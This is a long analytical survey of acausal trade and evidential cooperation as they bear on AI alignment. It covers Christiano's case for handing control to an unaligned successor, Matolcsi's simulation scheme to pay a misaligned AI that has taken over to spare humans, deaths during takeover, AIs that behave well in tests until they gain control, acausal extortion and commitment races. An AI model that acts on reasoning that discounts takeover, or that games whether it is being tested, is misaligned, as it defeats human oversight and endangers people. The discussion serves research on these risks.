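Soto also takes into account that work to make a misaligned AI more cooperative has an effect only if the AI ends up misaligned, both on Earth and for each of its counterparts. In the model, alignment is about equally hard for everyone. If Earth is more likely to succeed at alignment than most, its own work of this kind will probably have no effect while its counterparts' work does, so Earth gains more from the exchange than Finnveden's formula implies.

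### How much the projects can achieve

Finnveden's factor measures how much ECL changes the importance of helping strangers. He deliberately leaves out how important it was to begin with, which depends partly on how many civilizations an AI from Earth could help or harm and whether anyone can influence how it treats them. If a year's work has almost no chance of changing a misaligned AI's behavior, multiplying the work's value by 2.5 doesn't make it competitive with alignment.

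Finnveden notes that alignment also affects values other than the team's own, at least by changing how cooperative Earth's successor will be. Suppose the alignment project yields 0.3 units for the team's own values and another 0.4 for strangers, because an aligned successor would be more willing to trade. Its total worth under ECL is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.48, slightly more than the 0.45 from helping strangers directly.

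The team could also try to make an aligned AI more cooperative. The basic version of the model in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, which largely replicates unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook, compares three kinds of work: giving an AI one's own values, making it cooperative if it has them, and making it cooperative if it doesn't. Expected value depends on how often bargaining among all agents succeeds:

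*U* = *β* × *U*(good bargaining) + (1 − *β*) × *U*(bad bargaining),

where *β* is the rate of success. Suppose agents are equally likely to deal with one another whatever their values. If agents with one's own values are rare, making that whole group more cooperative does little for bargaining overall. But each member is a correspondingly larger part of the group, so making one more member cooperative raises the group's average by more. The two effects cancel, which leaves only the probability that Earth's AI turns out to be of that kind. The advice is therefore to work on the cooperativeness of whichever kind of AI is more likely.

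Given Greenblatt's estimate of a 35% chance of takeover by misaligned AI, that would mean working on aligned AI if the two kinds were equally easy to influence, but they probably aren't. Finnveden is inclined to leave most questions about what an aligned civilization should do to that civilization, which will know more and can still change its mind. Nobody will have a second chance to improve a misaligned AI that has taken over. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* adds that some traits that lead to morally good outcomes might be about as easy to train as obedience.

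The conclusion also changes if agents mostly deal with others who share their values, perhaps because similarly built minds communicate more easily. Making an aligned AI cooperative would then matter more, even if such AIs were rare. The size of each group could matter too. Raising the share of agents with one's values from 50% to 95% might make bargaining easier, while raising it from zero to 1% might make it harder by adding another party to a negotiation that already has many.

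### Benefits that many civilizations want

A cooperator can choose to provide a benefit that many different values favor, and Finnveden thinks preventing suffering may be one. Some people believe that a good future depends on getting many specifically human things right, while suffering alone is enough to make a future bad. If so, far more aliens may share their aversion to suffering than their idea of a good future. If ten times as many do, but their decisions correlate with ours only half as much on average, that would make preventing suffering five times as valuable relative to creating the good future. Finnveden says this is the implication of ECL he has thought about least.

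Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* extends this with a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. If they act alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilizations, which is a thousand times better by her own values.

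Agreements like this usually suffer from free-riding, but a person who accepts ECL can't expect to be the only one who keeps her galaxy for herself. The gain depends on how many correlated agents value the shared good compared with how many share her private goal, with each agent weighted by how strong the correlation is. Agents who value the shared good could be so much more numerous that each dollar she moves to it is matched by more than 10³⁰ dollars elsewhere. But the authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are linked, and therefore about how large this multiplier is.

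This ratio closely resembles Finnveden's, but it has no upper limit. In his formula, a benefit to one random stranger is never worth more than the same benefit to oneself, as long as *b* is no greater than *a*. A shared good can be worth far more, because each unit benefits everyone who wants it.

Such goods could make the successor's exact values less important. A mostly selfish human ruler and a misaligned AI would both have reason to devote nearly everything to flourishing if they cared even slightly about it. Suppose an AI values flourishing societies a thousandth as much as paperclips, but has a million times as much influence over agents who want flourishing as over agents who want paperclips. If it accepts ECL, it should stop making paperclips. An AI that doesn't care about flourishing at all has no such reason, so the argument depends on whether misaligned AIs would care at least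 slightly about some widely shared value.

It also depends on how the successor values additional resources. The thousandfold gain requires every extra galaxy to be worth as much as the last. Forethought points out that people today act more as if they had set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes. They rarely give much more after learning that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought. A successor with preferences like that would not respond to the multiplier at all.

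Cooperating agents also won't necessarily promote the most widely shared good. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as a good that all humanity shares. If there are a billion nationalists like her among ten billion people, she does better by coordinating with them than with everyone, because the larger group is only ten times the size. Correlated agents across the universe might similarly settle on something that suits minds like theirs. They could also agree on something worthless by human standards, such as keeping vast regions of space as nature reserves.

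### Does it matter less who takes over?

If ECL gives humans a reason to care about what distant misaligned AIs want, an AI takeover on Earth is a little less bad, because the AI would pursue goals that distant AIs may share. If humans put slightly less effort into preventing a takeover, that is evidence that distant AIs will make similar concessions to human values.

Finnveden accepts this reasoning in principle, but he gives a random AI's values at most half weight, so preventing takeover remains at least half as valuable as before. The weight depends on how much influence humans have over agents with those values, relative to their influence over agents who share human values.

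Even that discount applies only to takeovers by an AI that has universe-wide values, accepts ECL, and wants things that many distant cooperating AIs endorse. If no cooperator elsewhere cares about what it wants, letting it have its way benefits nobody who could return the favor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI has universe-wide values that distant cooperators share, and a 50% chance that such an AI accepts ECL. If its values deserve half weight when both conditions hold, preventing takeover loses only an eighth of its value.

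Including misaligned AIs doesn't greatly change how much humans should care about benefiting distant civilizations in general either. Finnveden doesn't expect civilizations run by misaligned AIs to greatly outnumber those with evolved values. If there are equally many of each, and humans have no more influence over the AIs than over evolved civilizations, including the AIs at most doubles total influence. ECL's factor of 2.5 would then rise to 5 at most, or to about 2.8 if influence over the AIs were a tenth as strong as over evolved civilizations. If the AIs share none of our values, influence weighted by shared values stays about the same.

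ECL also lowers the priority of preventing extinction from other causes, such as pandemics. If humanity disappears, aliens will eventually take some of the space it would have used, and intelligence may evolve on Earth again. Finnveden's rough figures imply that only about a tenth of the space humans would reach first would then stay empty. If humans cared about the newcomers' values as much as their own, preventing extinction would be only a tenth as valuable as if they didn't care about them at all. At the weight of 0.45 from his formula, it would be about 59% as valuable, compared with 84% at the weight of 0.18 that applies without ECL. ECL therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction by about 30%. It reduces the value of preventing AI takeover by only an eighth, so on these numbers preventing takeover becomes slightly more important relative to preventing other kinds of extinction.

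Similar reasoning applies to struggles over whose values an aligned AI should serve. Someone who supports faction A against faction B can fight for influence or work on something both factions want. If she chooses the shared goal, her choice is evidence that B's supporters on some distant planet do the same, so A loses less there. Finnveden thinks this matters little in practice, because the competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, isn't mainly about universe-wide values. He cares more about which side is more likely to cause a catastrophe along the way.

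### Christiano's case for handing over control

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyzes, arguing that it could sometimes be right to give the universe to an unaligned AI on purpose. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. His best guess was that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could change this estimate to anything from zero to more than 90%.

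Christiano's example is deliberately far-fetched. Humans simulate the evolution of life until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than their own, then show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilization did this, each would lose its own planet but gain the planet of another civilization that had simulated it. No one would have to risk extinction by trying to align an AI. But selfish civilizations would accept other civilizations' planets and keep their own, so Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilization first and handing over control only if it would do the same for others. If one civilization in ten passed, the search would take ten times as much computing.

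Finnveden's formula shows why the test is so important. Suppose handing over control gives 1 unit to a stranger, while gambling on alignment gives 0.9 units to one's own values in expectation. With a random recipient and Finnveden's numbers, the handover is worth only 0.45, so it is better than the gamble only if alignment has less than a 45% chance of success. If the test selects recipients in proportion to how strongly their choices correlate with ours, their average overlap with human values is Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ*c*(*i*), or about 39% instead of 18%. When this replaces *f* in the formula, the terms cancel and the handover is worth exactly 1, slightly more than the gamble. The gamble is better if more than a tenth of the civilizations that pass are impostors who want nothing humans value.

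Christiano thought the argument should also persuade people who reject acausal reasoning. Someone deciding whether to hand over a planet might herself be in a simulation that tests her generosity. If she is, agreeing gets her civilization out of the simulation.

Critics doubted that anyone could run the test. A generous civilization would have to recognize others that are generous only to the generous, and those civilizations would have to do the same. Nobody can simulate this in full, because a civilization needs more computing power than any civilization it simulates. The testers would have to predict what aliens would do in situations that take too much computing power to recreate, and one critic thought this might be about as hard as alignment itself. Christiano replied that the testers could run many smaller experiments, and that simulating a person who believes she has seen the result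 of a huge computation takes little more computing power than simulating her brain. That helps with individual decisions, but the aliens might realize that they are in a test and behave well until they have control.

Another objection is that the argument counts the same intuition twice. Part of its appeal comes from the golden rule, the idea that we should treat aliens as we would want them to treat us. If that intuition is about reciprocity, decision theory already accounts for it, and someone who also values the aliens for their own sake will be too generous. Christiano agreed that explaining the intuition through decision theory would weaken the case for treating it as evidence about values. Finnveden's formula adds *f* to what ECL recommends, so someone whose concern for aliens rests on a sense of fairness should use a lower *f* to avoid the same double counting.

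Other readers asked whether a good successor is just an aligned one, since a simulated civilization that deserved the universe would presumably share much of what humans care about. That is true of successors that are good because of what they do with Earth's region. But a successor can also be good indirectly, even if it shares no human values, if handing it control is evidence that someone elsewhere hands control to a civilization with human values. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about this second kind.

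These arguments don't support trusting whatever AI a company happens to build. Christiano warned that people may soon be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic, and that a being can deserve kindness without deserving control of the galaxies. He thought comparing AIs to corporations was at least as accurate as comparing them to children, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some distorted version of profit. So his doubts don't depend on the paperclip stereotype that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticizes. The argument depends on a rough symmetry between our position and the other party's, which exists for a civilization that evolved under conditions like ours but may not for an AI trained to do commercial work.

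Christiano still considered alignment by far the most likely route to a good outcome and saw a good unaligned successor as a backup plan. Even if humans could build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one because it leaves time to think before doing anything irreversible. An aligned successor could later decide to give galaxies to strangers, but humans could not take galaxies back from an unaligned AI that turned out to be the wrong choice.

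## Deals in which distant civilizations pay for human survival

After an AI takeover, humans would have nothing left to bargain with, but civilizations elsewhere might still bargain for them. If one of those civilizations built an aligned AI, that AI could spend some of its resources on the goals of misaligned AIs, which could in return spare the humans in their own worlds. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) works out a detailed version of this deal. Rolf Nelson suggested something similar on an online message board in 2007.

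### A test the AI might be taking

In Matolcsi's plan, future humans who have aligned their AI and control many galaxies use some of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is smart enough to take over its world but hasn't yet had time to build smarter successors. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the humans could set aside real planets, let life evolve there, and watch.

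When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans observe what it does next. To pass, it must stop anyone from building a rival AI, otherwise leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes smart enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

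An AI that has taken over can't tell whether its situation is real or simulated. Suppose a fifth of civilizations align their AIs, so that there are four real takeovers for every success, and each successful civilization runs 40 simulations. An AI that appears to have just taken over is then ten times as likely to be simulated as real. By sparing the humans, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, for an average gain of about nine. Once its commitment to spare them is in place, a real AI can still take the rest of the universe.

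Matolcsi would also pay for partial compliance. He would reduce the payment in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give two planets if it permanently left some population alive and free. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, had objected in an earlier essay that nobody knows how to specify what humans want precisely enough to put it in such a bargain. Matolcsi answers that an AI can predict fairly well what would count as leaving people alone, and that he isn't asking for the best possible future.

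### What the payment has to cover

Soares argued in his essay that an advanced decision theory doesn't make an AI generous. If a paperclip maximizer cooperates, it does so to get more paperclips, so somebody has to provide them. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, he added that the number of simulations makes no difference to such an AI, because it cares how many paperclips exist, not which of its copies are simulated. In the example above, 40 simulations that each provide ten planets are worth as much to it as one that provides 400, because either way AIs like it gain 400 planets and give up four.

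Greenblatt agrees and thinks the distant civilizations would not need simulations if they could predict the AI accurately enough. The plan would then be a model-based acausal trade between worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but he would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over has a cruder decision theory and bases its choice only on whether it is probably in a simulation.

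Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could simulate many young AIs that pursue their goals undisturbed, which would make its younger self more confident that it could safely ignore humans. Bushnaq expects the same result as in ordinary bargaining, with humans getting a share roughly proportional to their original chance of winning. Greenblatt thinks even a small chance would suffice, because a hundred-millionth of the resources should be enough to keep humans alive.

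An AI that spares Earth may lose more from the delay than from giving up the planet itself. Stripping Earth for materials could be the fastest way to start expanding into space, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that implies a loss of about one part in five billion of the reachable universe per year. If aliens are also expanding toward Earth, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million.

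Take the higher figure, and suppose that an AI spares humans only if it expects ten times what it gives up. If a share *s* of civilizations succeed and each failed world loses a year, every successful civilization has to pay a fraction

*y* = 10 × 10⁻⁸ × (1 − *s*) / *s*

of its resources.

| Share of civilizations that succeed | Fraction of resources each must pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10 million |
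| 20% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | everything |

The payment therefore stays small unless success is extremely rare. It is less certain that anyone would make it. Greenblatt suggested, as a conservative guess, that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of its share on saving others from extinction. That is a hundred-millionth of the total, which would just cover a year's delay at the higher figure and leave the AI no profit.

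### Who would pay for us in particular

Soares thinks that the difficulty of alignment and people's capabilities have probably already determined the outcome on Earth, and that we just don't know what it is. If so, nearly all the quantum branches that recently split from ours will end the same way.

Soares used coin tosses to illustrate the problem. If 75 quantum coin tosses would all have had to land differently for Earth to succeed, the successful branches make up about one part in 38 sextillion of the total. Even if they gave away everything they had, they couldn't get the failed branches a single star in return. Soares chose 75 because that is the point at which a trade for one star becomes impossible, and he didn't mean it as an estimate of Earth's chances.

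Matolcsi replied that the world is more chaotic than this, and that anyone who thought chance could make so little difference should give up on AI safety and buy mosquito nets. Greenblatt argued that whether Soares was ever born depended on chance events decades ago. If Soares's career lowers the probability of takeover by even one in ten billion, then small chance events can change the odds by that much, which is far more than one part in 38 sextillion. Soares agreed that a few decades are long enough for chance to produce a different population, possibly one that succeeds, but his pessimism was mainly about branches that split off in the last few years or later.

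Going further back brings in more payers, but they have more failed worlds to save and less attachment to the people in ours. The most remote potential payers are aliens. Soares compared humans who take credit for alien help to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says she would do the same if she were big and strong. Matolcsi thinks human and alien decisions are connected, because a human choice to pay after succeeding is evidence that other young civilizations make the same choice.

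The doubts about correlation across values apply to this reply when the payers are aliens. But aliens who pay out of kindness would do so whatever humans chose, so this part of the case doesn't require humans to have any acausal influence.

Each of these deals would require a civilization to keep giving up resources after its own danger had passed. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends are safe, he will decide that ten planets are too much to give for one, so he wanted to commit himself now. Wei Dai objected that nothing Matolcsi does today can bind his later self, any more than a child can bind an adult to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honor a child's solemn promise if it required only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai doubted the comparison, because money has diminishing returns for people today, while a future utilitarian might value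 the last galaxy as much as the first. Matolcsi ultimately promised only to support the plan if no serious new objection appears.

A successful civilization could also recreate Earth in its own universe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, said he wasn't sure he would prefer preventing extinction in another universe to doing this. Recreating Earth might appeal to someone who wants lives like ours to exist somewhere, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the particular people in a failed world to go on living there.

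### Finding the right worlds and the right AIs

Misaligned AIs will want different things. Soares imagined that some would want giant gold obelisks, and that survivors would struggle to work out what had killed their counterparts elsewhere. If a civilization offers paperclips to an AI that wants obelisks, the offer gives the AI no reason to spare anyone.

Matolcsi's solution is for payers to choose goals at random, so that nobody has to identify the AI that took over on Earth. Suppose there are a thousand equally common goals, and each successful civilization picks one and spends its whole payment on it. Only a thousandth of the successful civilizations then pay an AI that wants obelisks, but such AIs control only a thousandth of the failed worlds, so the payment per failed world is the same as if every AI wanted paperclips.

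This works only if the payers pick goals about as often as those goals really occur. Soares thought they couldn't come close. He compared the task to describing a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a box. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but very hard to pick out the arrangements that could have come from that corner. Similarly, he thought nearly all the AIs the payers imagined would never arise. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be no better at telling the difference. If it can't tell whether its world is a typical product of physics or of a simulator's imagination, strange details in what it sees shouldn't change its estimate.

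The two agreed to bet on the question and have judges decide. Soares reports under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that he conceded while they were settling the terms. Simulators could watch for real alien species in their own region and use the AIs those species build as their sample. Even a much cruder sample would work, as long as AIs couldn't predict how the sampled goals differ from the real ones.

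Soares kept his larger objection, which is that real aliens would have no need to hide or simulate anything. They could meet a misaligned AI at the edge of its territory and offer it a star for stored copies of its creators' minds. He thinks this is a better picture of how humans might survive, and that people should expect the result to be strange, since the aliens could want human minds for all kinds of reasons. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act on an agreement, and not just on a whim, isn't vanishingly small. But an AI that has scanned and killed everyone can still sell the scans, so a market in stored minds gives it much less reason to leave anyone physically alive.

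Other AIs might also outbid the civilizations paying for human survival. For example, an AI that values staples could offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi thinks few bidders would want Earth in particular as much as humans do. Greenblatt notes that an AI can sell the same stored mind to more than one buyer.

### Insurance between civilizations that might fail

Greenblatt defended the deal as insurance. In his example, the inhabitants of three planets each face an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI, and all would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that whoever keeps control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare the inhabitants there. If the AIs accept, everyone dies only if all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

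Soares answered that capable civilizations could think a little longer, discover that their own risk was low, and leave the deal. He compared them to people who won't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor. Greenblatt replied that those people might have agreed to share it at age ten, before anyone started smoking. An updateless civilization would still honor such an agreement after learning its own prospects. To Soares, this looks like a contract that becomes void if anyone reads it closely, because the members are supposed to ignore how competent they are even though competence affects how well they can judge the contract. He also thinks a capable civilization has better things to insure against, such as a small group of its own rebels launching a dangerous AI.

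The disagreement is partly about whether humanity would simply be asking for charity. Greenblatt understood Soares to put Earth's chance of avoiding AI takeover at about 15%. A civilization with that chance might end up being one of those that pay, so it would not simply be asking for charity. Greenblatt also argued that, even if alignment is unusually hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that now look about as competent as ours should succeed at it.

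Soares calculated that if members contribute a millionth of their resources, one in a thousand of them succeeds, and the AI demands a thousand times what it gives up, humans can expect about a trillionth of the universe. That would include many stars, but an AI in a hurry might not accept it. A trillionth makes up for less than two days of delay at Ord's rate, and less than an hour at Matolcsi's upper limit. If the AI has to wait a year, members have to contribute far more than a millionth.

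Soares also worries that failures are strongly correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is manageable and 40% of civilizations succeed, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that practically none do. Failures are more common if alignment is hard, so a civilization that has failed should think there is only a 37.5% chance that it is manageable and that anyone can pay. The deal can still work if the AI is just as uncertain. If it would receive ten times its sacrifice in the manageable case and nothing in the hard one, it expects 3.75 times its sacrifice, so it spares the humans in both cases. If it works out how hard alignment was before deciding, it spares them only in the manageable case. Matolcsi's requirement that the AI commit early is therefore useful even without simulations.

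The title of a May 2025 LessWrong post raises the question of whether civilizations that can rescue one another should randomize. There is a simple case for choosing an approach to alignment at random. Suppose only one of two approaches works, nobody can tell which, and all civilizations reason alike. If they all choose the same approach, there is a 50% chance that nobody is left to pay for a rescue. If each tosses a coin, about half of them will succeed, and none has lowered its own chance of success. But if one approach looks clearly better, every civilization that chooses the other makes its own failure more likely. If it has values that concern the whole universe, it may lose far more by those values than the better prospect of rescue is worth.

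James Faville, another participant in the discussion, guessed that humanity has a 30% chance of substantially surviving misalignment through some kind of insurance trade if nothing that takes fewer resources saves it. He separately gave about a 15% chance to survival through something resembling ECL. These are rough personal guesses, but high enough to matter to anyone whose main concern is whether people survive.

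### What happens during the takeover

An AI that fully accepted the deal might still kill many people while taking over. Matolcsi expects it to prefer a quick and certain takeover to a few extra planets, since a real AI that loses the race loses the whole universe. Greenblatt argues that the AI makes its most important decisions about human lives during the takeover and just afterward, when it may still be bad at predicting distant civilizations. If those civilizations know that its early behavior can't respond to what they will do, they have no reason to reward that behavior.

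Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) lists acausal compensation as one of several reasons an AI might keep humans alive. The AI might also care about them slightly, or expect aliens it meets to reward it for sparing them. But killing large numbers of people could make a takeover more likely to succeed, and some AIs might want people dead.

In a 2026 reply, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin reasons that humans would fight back, so an AI could kill them as a side effect of industrial growth only if it had disempowered them almost instantly. If that is right, the payment may have to compensate the AI for the danger of leaving an enemy alive, which could be much greater than the loss of a planet or a year. Habryka made a similar point about the period before the AI's victory is secure, when surviving humans might build a rival.

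The AI may also ignore the offer. Matolcsi lists this as one way the plan could fail, because an AI can be very good at practical politics and still dismiss arguments about simulations. Other AIs might have goals that no decent civilization would help them achieve.

### How much of the loss survival makes up for

Only civilizations that succeed at alignment can contribute to the fund. Habryka therefore describes such trades as a multiplier on success that doesn't change which worlds are better. If success is rare, the multiplier could be large for someone who cares about the survival of people in every world. At a success rate of one in a thousand, each success would have to cover 999 failures. But, as with other trades, a success that nobody could have predicted wouldn't save anyone in other worlds.

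For universe-wide values, the deal makes almost no difference to the value of alignment. Suppose again that each successor controls a thousand galaxies, now with 100 billion stars each, and that 20% of civilizations succeed. By the earlier formula, a successful civilization gives up the resources of 40 million stars, and the humans in each of four failed worlds keep one planet. Matolcsi says this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, but it changes the value of alignment by less than one part in a million.

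Such deals could matter a lot to someone who cares mostly about people alive today. If we accept Faville's 30% and assume that everyone dies without a deal, someone who cares only about the survival of people alive today should consider a misaligned takeover 30% less bad than she did before taking deals into account. Someone who divides her concern equally between those people and the future of the galaxies should consider it 15% less bad.

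A deal could recover much more if the AI wanted something limited, such as its own survival or the completion of one large task. Matolcsi suggested that payers could guarantee such an AI what it wants if it builds an aligned successor and hands over control. Humans would then get nearly the whole universe at little loss to the AI. Greenblatt objected that an AI willing to give up the universe for so little would attract many other bidders, who would raise their offers until humans gained almost nothing. Matolcsi agreed that this version probably wouldn't work.

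## Threats, hasty commitments and the dispositions of the successor

The deals described so far leave both sides better off. But a civilization that adjusts its behavior to what distant agents would do is open to threats as well as offers. Suppose a distant AI commits to filling some of its galaxies with suffering unless Earth's successor makes paperclips. The two can't communicate, but the successor may give in if it works out that such an AI probably exists and if it cares enough about the suffering. The AI has a reason to make the threat only if it predicts that the successor will give in.

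### Harm at a distance

Wei Dai thinks a civilization descended from humans may do most of its good or harm through its acausal influence on the rest of the multiverse, because the part of the universe that Earth can reach is so small. Dai expects an aligned successor to influence the multiverse for the better and a misaligned AI to influence it for the worse. If so, the harm a misaligned AI does elsewhere could far outweigh anything it does for human-like values in its own region as its side of a trade.

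Dai also suggests that the harm might come about because some distant AIs may be vulnerable to manipulation, or even takeover, by acausal means. An AI might, for example, start thinking about powerful strangers before it has learned to ignore their threats. Misaligned AIs would compete with aligned civilizations for control of these vulnerable AIs. The earlier model with two kinds of successor doesn't include threats or manipulation, so in that model an extra misaligned AI never makes human values worse off.

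Greenblatt's argument about size, mentioned earlier, was a reply to Dai. He argued that a small region limits a successor's influence elsewhere in the same proportion as it limits the good the successor can do at home. He agrees with Dai that most of the value or harm may still come from acausal dealings, but doubts that much of it would come from extortion.

Greenblatt thinks agents are unlikely to extort more than 5% of all usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them. His guess for the gains from trade is 10%. In the example with a thousand galaxies, an aligned successor would gain about 100 galaxies' worth through trade. A misaligned AI that extorted a full share would take at most 50, and only some of those would otherwise have served human values. Preventing this extortion would add at most 5% to the thousand galaxies that alignment is worth at home. Greenblatt says he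 is wildly uncertain about both percentages.

Counting extorted resources also leaves out the harm done when a victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Greenblatt guesses that the worst use of a given amount of computing is perhaps five times as bad as the best use is good. At that rate, an enemy that devoted 200 galaxies to whatever humans most want to prevent would cancel out the value of a thousand flourishing ones. He expects threats to be carried out rarely, because doing so wastes resources. Dai is less optimistic and gives some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. His best guess is that a universe controlled by a misaligned AI would be worse than an empty one.

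### Racing to commit first

Powerful agents might often carry out threats that benefit nobody. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats unless it expects this to invite many more. Whoever commits first therefore tends to win. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, so the best move is to throw out your steering wheel before the other driver does.

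Suppose two civilizations must divide 10 units. If neither commits to a demand, they take 5 each. If one commits to taking 8 and the other learns of this before committing itself, the other settles for 2, since a fight would leave both with nothing. If both commit to 8 before learning about each other, they fight. A civilization gains by committing if it thinks the chance that the other has committed is below 60%. If each commits independently with 60% probability, neither can do better by changing its policy. They then fight 36% of the time, and each averages 3.2 units instead of 5.

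An agent is first if it makes its commitments before it learns about the other side's, and the dates matter little. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining worsens the pressure to commit early, because many others are modeling the agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them. The agent can't bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more likely it is to discover a commitment that it has to accommodate. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

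Correlated decisions offer some protection. If two civilizations are certain to make the same choice, committing to 8 yields nothing and holding back yields 5, so an evidential reasoner holds back. In this example, influence of three eighths is enough to deter her if the other side would otherwise hold back. But agents with different values are the most likely to come into conflict, and they may have much less influence over each other than that.

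Even commitments that seem fair can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example of three players, two of whom want the same thing, the pair gets about two thirds of the surplus under Nash and half under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the pair follows Nash and the third player follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, each side thinks the other is demanding too much, and they go to war.

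One objection to worrying about commitment races is that people seldom threaten each other or fight at great cost. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that people behave brutally when there is no authority to restrain them. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for other silly arguments for acting at once, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be more important than aligning an AI's values.

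An aligned successor could also make these mistakes, and they might damage human values more than a misaligned AI's would. Enemies in a feud punish an AI by attacking what it cares about, which means paperclips for a paperclip maximizer but the things humans value for an aligned AI. Kokotajlo remarks that in the second case we would wish we had built the paperclip maximizer. Humans could also cause such a mistake by training an early AI to insist on a rule of fairness that nobody had thought through.

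### Committing to a later judgment

Greenblatt thinks a basic commitment would avoid most of these problems. The agent resolves that once it understands what the right process for making commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that process from the start, whatever it has learned in the meantime. This lets it take its time. If it learns that a rival has committed to taking 8 of the 10 units, and later concludes that it should always have refused anything below 5, it will refuse the 2 on offer. A rival who predicted this would gain nothing by committing to 8. Greenblatt thinks it isn't obvious that this works, but he expects it to work well enough in practice.

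The remedy deters only rivals who can predict it. It also does little to help the two AIs that punish bullies, since they could both reflect for a long time and still settle on different rules. A more cautious policy, which could be combined with the remedy, is for a young AI to keep learning about most subjects but put off thinking in detail about agents that might exploit it.

Other proposals are meant to limit the damage when bargaining fails. Forethought describes "surrogate goals", which an agent adopts so that others will threaten those goals instead of its original ones. For example, an AI might come to dislike a certain harmless pattern as much as it dislikes suffering. An extorter could then threaten to produce the pattern and have as much leverage as if they had threatened to cause suffering. If the AI refused and the extorter carried out the threat, the result would be harmless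 patterns instead of suffering. This works only if others believe that the AI has the new goal and will keep it as it modifies itself.

### Learning too much too soon

Taking time to think is also risky for evidential reasoners, because they may learn things that remove their reasons to cooperate. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* identifies two main dangers: an agent may learn too much about its own bargaining position, or it may lose its correlation with the agents it was cooperating with.

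To see the first danger, suppose that either Alice or Bob will receive 100 units of resources, with equal probability, and that each gets value equal to the square root of the resources spent on their values. If the winner keeps everything, each has an expected value of 5. If they agree that the winner will spend half on the other's values, each gets about 7 whoever wins. But if Alice learns that she has won before she commits, the deal would reduce what she gets from 10 to about 7, so she backs out. A successor could be in the same position if it learns how rich it is compared with other civilizations, or how rare its values are.

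The second danger arises when an agent hands over to a later version of itself. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each build a successor, which can pay $1 to send the other side $10. If both build cooperative successors, the two will almost certainly make the same choice, so both will pay. But Alice believes that her choice of what to build is no evidence about what Bob builds or what any successor does. She will receive whatever Bob's successor sends regardless of what she builds, so she builds a successor that never pays. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to benefit the agents it was correlated with when it chose that successor, rather than act on the successor's own new correlations.

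This complicates the hope of leaving cooperation to a wiser successor. If a person reasons evidentially, and her choices are evidence only about people who share her values, she has no reason to want a successor that trades with strangers, even if the successor's choices are excellent evidence about the strangers' choices. From her point of view, it would be giving galaxies away. Finnveden's argument assumes, however, that distant agents can't predict what she does. If they can predict what kind of successor she builds and respond to it, a cooperative one may be worth building.

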